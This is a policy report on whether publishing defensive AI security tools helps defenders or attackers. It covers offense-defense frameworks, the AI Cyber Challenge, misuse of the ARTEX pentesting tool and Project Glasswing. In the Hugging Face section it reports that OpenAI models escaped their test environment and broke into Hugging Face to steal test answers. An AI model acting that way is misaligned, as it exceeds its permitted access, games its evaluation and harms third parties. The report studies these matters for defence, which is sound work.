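Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They said that decentralised defence might work if the world had half a century to build it, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, the world would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

Buterin largely accepts this, and *d/acc* proposes two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. The second is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week, and nobody could authorise one chip without authorising all others.

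He calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The second also centralises control, with the safeguard that the three bodies can only let every chip run or stop them all, so they cannot favour anyone.

His 2025 essay adds that fast progress would help defenders too. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors. Kokotajlo doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would be in a position to help, because he expects power to have concentrated by then. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome. Tom Davidson, another participant in that discussion, thought a six-month lead was tolerable because both the defences and a takeover would need years of physical construction.

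A six-month lag matters more when progress is faster. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every six months. A rival six months behind then always has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lag is six doublings, which makes the leader 64 times as capable. Buterin had raised this worry himself in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that a small lead would keep widening under faster-than-exponential growth, and that a sudden breakthrough might let one developer take over everything.

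He concludes that defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one developer gets far ahead, and that spreading technology is therefore a way to keep defence possible. Kokotajlo agreed that blanket hostility to open source is becoming riskier. But publication evens out power only if the leaders take part. A leading laboratory that keeps its own work secret can still use everything its rivals publish. A coalition that is behind could therefore help the leader by publishing, unless its work is mainly useful for protection.

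Buterin does not think openness alone justifies speeding up the most advanced AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he takes fast progress seriously, contrasting the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but still opposes having a well-meaning laboratory race to build dangerous AI before everyone else. He claims only medium confidence. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), the essay calls for international oversight alongside open models and distributed defences, so he does not expect publication to be enough on its own.

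### Commercial interests

Many of those making these arguments have a financial interest in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. CFG points out that a developer may give a model away to increase demand for its other products. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and by July it had filed for a share listing, according to Bove. Schneier suggested that withholding Mythos Preview was a good way to raise the company's valuation, and that Anthropic appeared to lack the resources for a general release.

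Buterin has money at stake too. iProUP reports that in September 2026 he said he was betting about 90% of his wealth on AI ultimately favouring the defenders of cryptocurrency systems. This gives him a reason to want his optimism to be right, though he would lose heavily if it were wrong.

These interests matter most where outsiders cannot check a claim. Anthropic gained publicity from the HAWK result, but anyone could test its code. NVIDIA says open models are "essential" for cybersecurity, and it would sell more chips if defenders agreed. Its statement is a judgement about what defenders need, so outsiders cannot test it in the same way.

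## How can one judge whether publishing a defence helps defenders more than attackers?

To judge which side would gain more from a particular publication, one can compare the harm it makes easier with the harm it helps to prevent. The general arguments for secrecy and openness do not settle individual cases. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose this comparison for deliberate misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, and list the factors that decide which harm is greater. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news with it. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted a way to check whether such arguments apply to AI.

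### What attackers gain

The first factor in the framework is counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could have built GPT-2, but most fraudsters do not. Counterfactual possession also depends on what is published. Many groups can rebuild a model from a paper, but few outside the research community could have come up with the idea behind it.

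To benefit from published research, attackers must also be able to understand and apply it. Some never read research or would not understand it, and others lack the money or skills to turn a paper into an attack. A ready-to-use tool removes most of these obstacles.

Shevlane and Dafoe treat transferability as part of this ability to apply knowledge. One of their examples is Grover, a University of Washington model that could write fake news and detect it. The researchers ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed. These were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

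Attackers of middling ability gain the most from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The range depends on what the developer releases. A new scientific insight mostly helps very capable groups that had nearly discovered it. Code helps less capable groups, because experts could have written it from the paper, and model weights help groups that cannot pay for training.

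### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Large technology companies often have to build the defences against AI misuse, and many of their researchers could make the same discovery. Publication then adds little to what they can do. It can still warn them, but only if they had overlooked the danger.

A warning is more useful if it leads more people or organisations to look for a solution, and if a solution exists. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of a system's basic design. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because no defence is adequate and publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would not help anyone build a better shelter. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers also have the advantage in biology at present, and that AI may increase it.

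Even a good fix may be expensive to deploy widely. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but flaws in physical locks can't be fixed that way. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

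### Why software norms may not fit AI

For a software flaw, most of these factors favour disclosure. A maintainer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Disclosing software flaws still helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. These results concern attacks, so they do not show whether defenders gained more than they lost.

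Many misuses of AI exploit social habits rather than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. A program that detected artificial voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

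Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, are more optimistic about learning from software. They argue that hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw in place for someone else to find, and that other designers learn from published attacks what to avoid. But they also list ways in which AI is different. People who know exactly what an AI system measures can game the measure, so full disclosure can make the system less useful, and they know of no good parallel for this in security research. Misuse detectors have this problem, so the two papers disagree less about detectors than their general conclusions suggest.

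Much of the defensive AI of 2026 finds ordinary software flaws, a use Shevlane and Dafoe did not have in mind. The norms of software security suit a report on a single flaw, but not necessarily the tool that found it, because the tool can find others.

### Open-source software and military bases

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why soldiers tend to trust secrecy while programmers tend to distrust it. In its example, a pit hidden under leaves may well catch the first intruder, but others soon learn to walk around it. Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption again and again and tell each other what they find, so secrets about these defences do not last. A hidden camera can stay secret for longer because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

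Attackers learn something each time a misuse detector openly refuses a request, but very little when it silently alerts the company's staff. Secrecy should therefore last longer for silent monitoring. Swire thought that better security alone would probably not justify opening up a surveillance system, though there might be other reasons to do so.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help defenders and attackers. In the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while in the military case the reverse is true. Swire called the case where both sides gain a lot "information sharing" and the case where neither gains much "the public domain".

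Disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use a system and nobody can contact only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. An army knows who its members are and can give them orders, so it gains little from telling the public. A coalition could be in either position. It can privately instruct its members' ministries, much as an army would, but it cannot do that for every hospital and volunteer programmer in the world.

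Swire also expected monopolies and government agencies to keep more secret than is good for society. A coalition of governments would have the same incentive, so it has reason to write down its estimates rather than rely on a general sense that secrecy is safer.

### A simple formula

The following formula is this report's own simplification of these factors, not one that Shevlane and Dafoe propose:

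**Change in expected harm = G(1 − a)u − B(1 − d)r**

G is the harm that attackers could do with the knowledge, a is the chance that they would get it without publication, and u is the share of attackers able to use it. B is the harm that defenders could prevent with the knowledge, d is the chance that they would have it without publication, and r is the share of defenders who act in time. If the result is positive, publication increases harm.

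High transferability raises G, because a defence that attackers can easily convert lets them do more damage. If no effective solution exists, B is close to zero. r is lower when too few people are working on solutions or when solutions are costly to spread.

All the numbers in the table are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Case | G | a | u | B | d | r | Harm added | Harm prevented | Change |
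|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw-finding tool | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 35 | −25 |
| Flaw-finding tool, slow repair | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Weights of a misuse detector | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48 | 15 | +33 |

With these numbers, a coalition should publish the flaw-finding tool if half of the defenders act in time, because most attackers would soon have something similar anyway, while many defenders would not. Publication does more harm than good if r, the share of defenders who act in time, falls below one in seven. At one in ten, the net harm is slight.

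It is realistic to worry that defenders will patch flaws too slowly. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman argued that AI has made finding and reporting flaws much cheaper, but that patching has not become cheaper or faster at the same rate. A coalition that wanted to publish a tool for finding flaws might therefore do more good by first paying people to write and install patches.

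Even if every defender acted in time, the result for publishing the detector's weights would still be +18, which counts against publishing. It would become negative only if a rose above 0.75, for example because thieves were very likely to steal the weights anyway.

### Estimating the terms

Good measurements of these quantities are scarce. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, found no public benchmark for the offence-defence balance when such systems work on their own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* reports that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare the models with tools that people already have. Without that comparison, *a* is hard to estimate. Recent models of the problem do show what an estimate should take into account.

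The answer depends partly on how long withholding delays each group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns some of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors into a mathematical model in which each group has a constant chance per month of obtaining a substitute for a withheld AI model. If the average wait is T, the chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). If T is six months, roughly the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, this chance is 0.39 after three months and 0.86 after a year. A coalition that needs three months to protect a power grid should use the three-month figure.

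Defenders sometimes find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, if the model is not released, defenders wait an average of eight months for a substitute and attackers wait five years. Releasing the model then adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after one year as to the defenders'.

Commey also separates capable attackers, who can steal or buy a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is freely available. Averaging the two groups together can be misleading, as another set of invented numbers shows. The gain in the table is (1 − a)u, the chance that an attacker both lacked the knowledge and can use it.

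| Attacker | a | u for a published method | Gain from the method | u for a ready-to-use tool | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Criminal group | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Lone amateur | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The criminal group gains by far the most from the method because it has the skill to use it but probably doesn't already know it. The average gain is 0.17. Averaging a and u separately and then multiplying them would give 0.29, which is much too high, because the attackers who can use the knowledge are mostly the ones who already have it. A ready-to-use tool helps the amateur most, so a coalition might reasonably publish a method but withhold the tool.

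The security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has found that several researchers using AI tend to discover the same bug at the same time, often on the same day. The kernel's guide to reporting flaws, *Security bugs*, therefore says that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as already public. Even so, the guide warns reporters not to publish the code that triggers the bug.

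This suggests that attackers with similar tools would often find the same flaws, though bug reporters are not a sample of attackers. It also suggests that d is high. If both a and d were 0.9 in the original flaw-finding case, publication would add 5 units of harm and prevent 5. Simultaneous discovery is therefore better support for the claim that publication matters little than for the claim that it helps.

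*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models each flaw as a race between attackers and defenders. Attackers have to find the flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The paper estimates the chance that each step succeeds in a given week, then adds up the average waits to get each side's total time. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attackers would need about 39 weeks and defenders about 35 to ship a patch. With Claude Mythos Preview, attackers would need about 7 weeks and defenders about 10. In either case, users would take roughly another nine weeks to install the patch.

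When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview in the simulation, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' losses barely changed. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers stayed one model behind, the frequency was 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being ahead, not from better AI as such, which supports vetted access as an alternative to immediate publication. However, the success rates are estimates from five simulated experts, all running on one OpenAI model, so the direction of the result is more credible than the number of weeks.

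### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for the fact that a coalition can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. Suppose the coalition thinks that r for its flaw-finding tool is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Publishing now gives an average result of −11. Waiting until it knows r, and publishing only if r is 0.5, gives an average of −12.5. Waiting is therefore better if the delay does less than 1.5 units of harm. It may do more than that if attackers are already exploiting flaws that the tool would find.

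Rare catastrophes are harder to include. If publishing the tool also created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing a million units, it would add 100 units of expected harm and raise the total from −25 to +75. At 1 in 100,000, the total would be −15 and publication would still look right. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. Where a disaster of that size is plausible, the coalition would do better to set a limit on the risk it will accept than to rely on the expected total.

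The formula also omits benefits outside security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude economic growth, scientific progress and public knowledge of what laboratories are doing, and say that these might justify a publication that harms security. Such benefits could change many decisions. In Commey's model, benefits such as privacy, competition and local control affected the choice of policy at least as much as how quickly attackers found substitutes.

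Commey's results are also a reason not to rely on any one set of numbers. Commey compared four policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations when the range of assumptions was narrow, and in 32.3% when it was wide.

Finally, the formula covers one release at a time, although one laboratory's decision affects what others do. Suppose ten laboratories have similar misuse detectors, and each believes there is a 90% chance that another laboratory will publish its detector's weights, in which case its own release would make no difference to attackers or defenders. Each laboratory then calculates the expected harm of its own release as 3.3 units instead of 33, which a modest commercial benefit is enough to outweigh. If all ten publish for this reason, the total expected harm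 is still 33 units.

Shevlane and Dafoe would prevent this by leaving other researchers' likely publications out of the calculation. They suggest that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Commey, by contrast, counts releases by competitors and foreign developers. It makes sense for a coalition to count releases by outsiders but not by its own members, because it can bind only its members to a common rule.

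A common rule must also account for small increases in risk that add up. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report (2025)* calls this the "boiling frog" problem and says companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly recommend judging a line of research, not just a single paper. GPT-2's text was hard to steer, so some people thought it useless for disinformation, but later models had begun to remove that weakness by the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

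## What has happened when defenders used openly released AI?

The quantities in the formula are hard to estimate in advance, so evidence from actual releases is useful. The fullest record comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws, then released the code openly. In another case, in July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to investigate a break-in.

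### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs software flaws without human help.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the teams' code, the organisers' database and conversations with both groups. The organisers had copied 24 real open-source programs in C or Java and planted flaws in most of them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. For each flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, such as a file that crashed the program, and write a repair that stopped the crash without breaking anything else. The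 systems ran for about 143 hours, and nobody could intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

A repair earned up to six points and a triggering input up to two, and both lost value as the deadline approached. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13% of its score.

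According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so these shares may appear as 77% and 61% in older accounts. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and repaired 25%.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per competition task. This is not the cost per repaired flaw, and it presumably excludes the cost of building the systems and checking their results.

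### What decided the results

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Much of the gap came from Team Atlanta's system staying online. The Trail of Bits system stopped working after the third of seven phases, and the system from Theori, which came third, stopped after the fourth. Another system generated more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Theori would have finished second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

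To see how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on them under ideal conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant, correctly repaired 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. The researchers concluded that a system that reliably did only the basics would have placed in the top three.

The finalists did find 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models. Some flaws appear only when a program reads a valid file in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Fuzzing's random changes rarely produce such a file, but a language model can read the code that handles the format and write one.

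Repairs were less dependable, because a repair can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, the simple tools often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the underlying mistake. Claude Code's repairs passed the automatic tests for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its repairs for 20 of them. Most finalists did better, though the accuracy of their repairs ranged from 23% to 100%. The competition also relied on automatic tests, so a maintainer might reject the repairs for some of the 43 repaired flaws.

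Several of the people who wrote *SoK* belonged to finalist teams or helped run the competition. They also reported their own systems' failures, which makes their account easier to trust. They could make the comparison only because the teams had agreed to release their work openly.

### From published code to working tools

All seven teams released their systems, and the online archive of the competition (AIxCC) also offers the challenges and the competition software. On the ladder of openness, this was mostly a release of code. The systems query language models, nearly all of which were closed commercial models. Only one team used an open-weight model it had adapted itself. Anyone who downloads one of these systems therefore still has to pay for a model, and could lose access to it in a cut-off like the one in June 2026.

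The code was also hard to run. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) described the systems as "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. Each team had written its own software for tracking spending and testing repairs, and nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's repair tool.

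This description is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues' own survey lists local versions or instructions for four of the seven systems, and Trail of Bits' *Buttercup* describes the company's system as able to run on a single laptop. Chin and colleagues were also presenting a remedy, a free framework called OSS-CRS that runs different teams' systems on one machine and shares findings between them.

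Moving three parts of Atlantis into the framework took a little over eight working days. Chin and colleagues then ran it on eight open-source programs, with limits of 24 hours per program and $50 of language model use per run. It found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe. This is good evidence that the obstacle was engineering, and that a coalition could remove it cheaply by paying for a usable version before a release. But by then, about seven months had passed since the first teams published their code.

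The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took on OSS-CRS in April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, so closed models had moved well ahead by the time the open systems became convenient to use. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for April record that the framework now included all the finalists' flaw-finding systems, but that work on running it remotely had stalled because there was no cloud account. In June, an OpenSSF group was considering a proposal to support systems that write new fuzzing harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the code under test.

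Trail of Bits maintains Buttercup separately and has committed prize money to the work, according to OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Buttercup's upkeep therefore depends on one company's goodwill and on money that will run out.

### What the systems have found since

DARPA initially announced 18 unplanted flaws, but Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that a non-profit, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, arranged for specialists to check the findings before reporting them. The specialists reproduced 27 issues, but some were not useful to maintainers because developers had already fixed them or because they did not count as security flaws under the project's own rules. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns its users to expect errors when it processes a file,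 so its maintainers learn nothing new from a file that merely causes an error.

Several teams have continued the search. The table gives the latest counts from Woeste and from FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, which one of the finalist teams published in spring 2026.

| Team | Flaws reported or found | Where | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 103 | 56 projects | 70 confirmed |
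| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and other programs | No figure given |

The FuzzingBrain team reports a false-alarm rate of under 5%, and maintainers' confirmations broadly support this self-reported figure. Before reporting a crash, the team reproduces it in two separate ways and checks it against what the project's maintainers accept as a security flaw. In two weeks of work on libraries used by the Chromium browser, it reported 30 flaws and discarded another 52 crashes.

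These results show that the systems work on real software. They are weaker evidence for publishing the systems, because all three teams in the table used ones they had built and could have kept private. The benefits that clearly depended on publication are the comparison by Zhang and colleagues and the framework that brings the finalists' systems together. Maintainers may be running the systems on their own code without announcing it, but the strongest evidence for release would be a record of flaws found by people outside the competition.

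Maintainers' time also limits what these tools can achieve, whether open or closed. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them (6%). The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month but was receiving about 70 by August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

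The competition emphasized repairs to help with this, since a report with a working repair leaves a maintainer less to do. But a wrong repair that passes the tests can take up more of a maintainer's time than it saves. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that when the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written repairs by hand, 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Choosing among repairs from several systems reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. For now, a coalition that released such a system would also need to pay for human reviewers.

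Some of the released designs may also be going out of date. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it read and tested the code itself, but none when it was limited to assisting a fuzzer. All seven finalists relied partly on fuzzing, which is best at finding crashes.

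The comparison is not entirely fair to fuzzing, because Anthropic chose a type of bug that fuzzers are bad at finding. Newer models had also memorized most of the bugs made public by the end of 2024, which may have helped them when they read the code. Still, the same reading method found one bug with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, and 15 with Claude Mythos 5.2. Users of OSS-CRS can switch to a newer model by editing a settings file, so the open code can benefit from progress in closed models as long as its users have access to them.

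### Have attackers used open security tools?

There appear to be no public reports of attackers using the competition's systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who privately searched an open-source program for flaws would leave no trace on anyone else's network. The difficulty of running the systems would have held back attackers as well as defenders, but they are becoming easier to run as OSS-CRS improves.

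Attackers have used a similar open tool. ARTEX is a program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in, so that companies can test their own defences. Its developer published it on 26 July 2026, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers were using it within weeks. A group with links to China used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had got inside nine of them.

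The developer withdrew the code in October, but users had already made more than 12,000 copies, and modified versions were still circulating. Publishing the code was as irreversible as releasing a model's weights. ARTEX has also been used for defense. WorkOS, a company that a researcher's ARTEX agent accidentally broke into, now uses the tool to test its own systems.

ARTEX contains no AI model, so its users must connect one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI says attackers mostly choose Chinese models, especially those from DeepSeek that are cheap and seldom refuse a request presented as a security test. Attackers have also used a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, alongside ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

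The extent of the misuse is uncertain. On 23 November, the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, counted more than 4,200 servers running ARTEX or similar tools, but some belong to legitimate testers. Three days later, the company ThreatBook withdrew the open version of a comparable tool because of misuse and kept a closed version for verified businesses (*CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*, Infosecurity Magazine).

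The competition's systems and ARTEX differ on Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. A cyber reasoning system examines source code and produces a crash and a proposed repair. An attacker would still have to turn the crash into a way of taking control, then find a victim running the flawed program. ARTEX carries out the whole attack against live systems, so an attacker needs much less skill and its transferability is close to complete. A coalition could therefore reasonably publish a tool that repairs source code while restricting one that breaks into running networks, even if it built both for defence.

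### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face published its own account on 16 July, before it knew where the attack had come from.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that sorts security alerts helped to detect the break-in. Staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, which run on the providers' own computers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker.

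The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company. They used the model to reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

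*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face's account mentions using the model only for the later analysis. GLM-5.2 made the clean-up faster but did not stop the intrusion.

GLM-5.2 also did not need to be as capable as the attacking models. Business Insider, as quoted by Forlini, considered it about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies one of the attacking models as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that OpenAI called the other even more capable. Reading a log is easier than planning a break-in, so being a few months behind the best closed models may matter little for this kind of work.

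### Local control or open weights?

Hugging Face benefited from having a model that would do the work, keeping its data in-house and not needing anyone's permission. Open weights provided all three, but other arrangements could have provided some of them. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two alternatives: vetted access to a hosted model, and a closed model licensed to run on the customer's own machines.

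| What the company needed | Hosted model with vetted access | Closed model run locally under licence | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of real attack code | Yes, if the provider relaxes its safeguards | Yes, if the model does not refuse | Yes, in this case |
| Data kept in-house | No | Yes | Yes |
| No need for a developer's approval | No | No | Yes |

The refusals are therefore a reason to avoid safeguards that treat every customer alike, and only indirectly a reason to release open weights. A provider that had already checked Hugging Face's identity might have allowed the analysis, but outsiders can't test this because Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. Keeping the data in-house is a reason for local control, which a developer can grant to one customer without publishing the weights.

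Only the freedom to act without approval depends on open weights. That freedom matters most to organisations that a provider would approve slowly or not at all, such as a small company in a country that has lost access to American models. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. An organisation could also apply for vetted access in advance, so either kind of preparation could have avoided the delay.

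Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had unusually good access to the hardware and skills needed to run one. A hospital that had to rent machines would have given up some of the privacy that Hugging Face valued.

People drew different policy conclusions from the incident. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that American models should not have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open source is the fastest way to equip defenders, a view that suits his company's business. NVIDIA soon used the case to promote its new industry alliance for open defensive AI.

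Hugging Face is more cautious in its own report, writing that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. That reading is better, because the problem was that providers could not tell defenders from attackers, and removing the safeguards would give both the same freedom. The incident is also a single case, described by the company involved, with no comparison of how a closed model would have performed on the same log. It supports keeping a local model in reserve more strongly than any general rule about publication.

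### Open safety classifiers

Neither case provides much evidence about openly released safety classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models or the tools from ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source software for online safety. A maintainer can confirm software flaws one by one, but to judge a classifier, a platform would have to compare how much harmful material it caught and how many innocent messages it blocked before and after adopting the classifier. It would also have to keep measuring for months, since good early results might not last once attackers had practised on their own copies.

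## Can defenders get access without full publication?

Vetted access and coordinated disclosure help some defenders while keeping everyone else out, at least for a time. Anthropic used both with Mythos Preview. A third, newer arrangement, called tiered release, comes from biology. Researchers publish a paper openly, while an outside body decides who may see its sensitive data.

### Project Glasswing

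Defenders with vetted access usually don't receive a copy of the model. They send requests to it on the provider's computers, and the provider can monitor those requests.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain software that many others depend on. Members include Cloudflare and Cisco, and IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* also names Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike. Partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with a focus on power, water, health care and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement. AI Brief's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing after early partners find 10,000 severe flaws* (2026) reports that the new partners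 had to meet security requirements before using the model. The company had said it would work with the American and allied governments on adding partners.

Nearly all the published results come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software. One partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (91%) to be real and 1,094 to be serious. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

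Anthropic expected more patches to follow, since many reports were only weeks old, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to write them. Companies patched their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Having staff who could change the code seems to have mattered more for getting flaws patched than having the best model.

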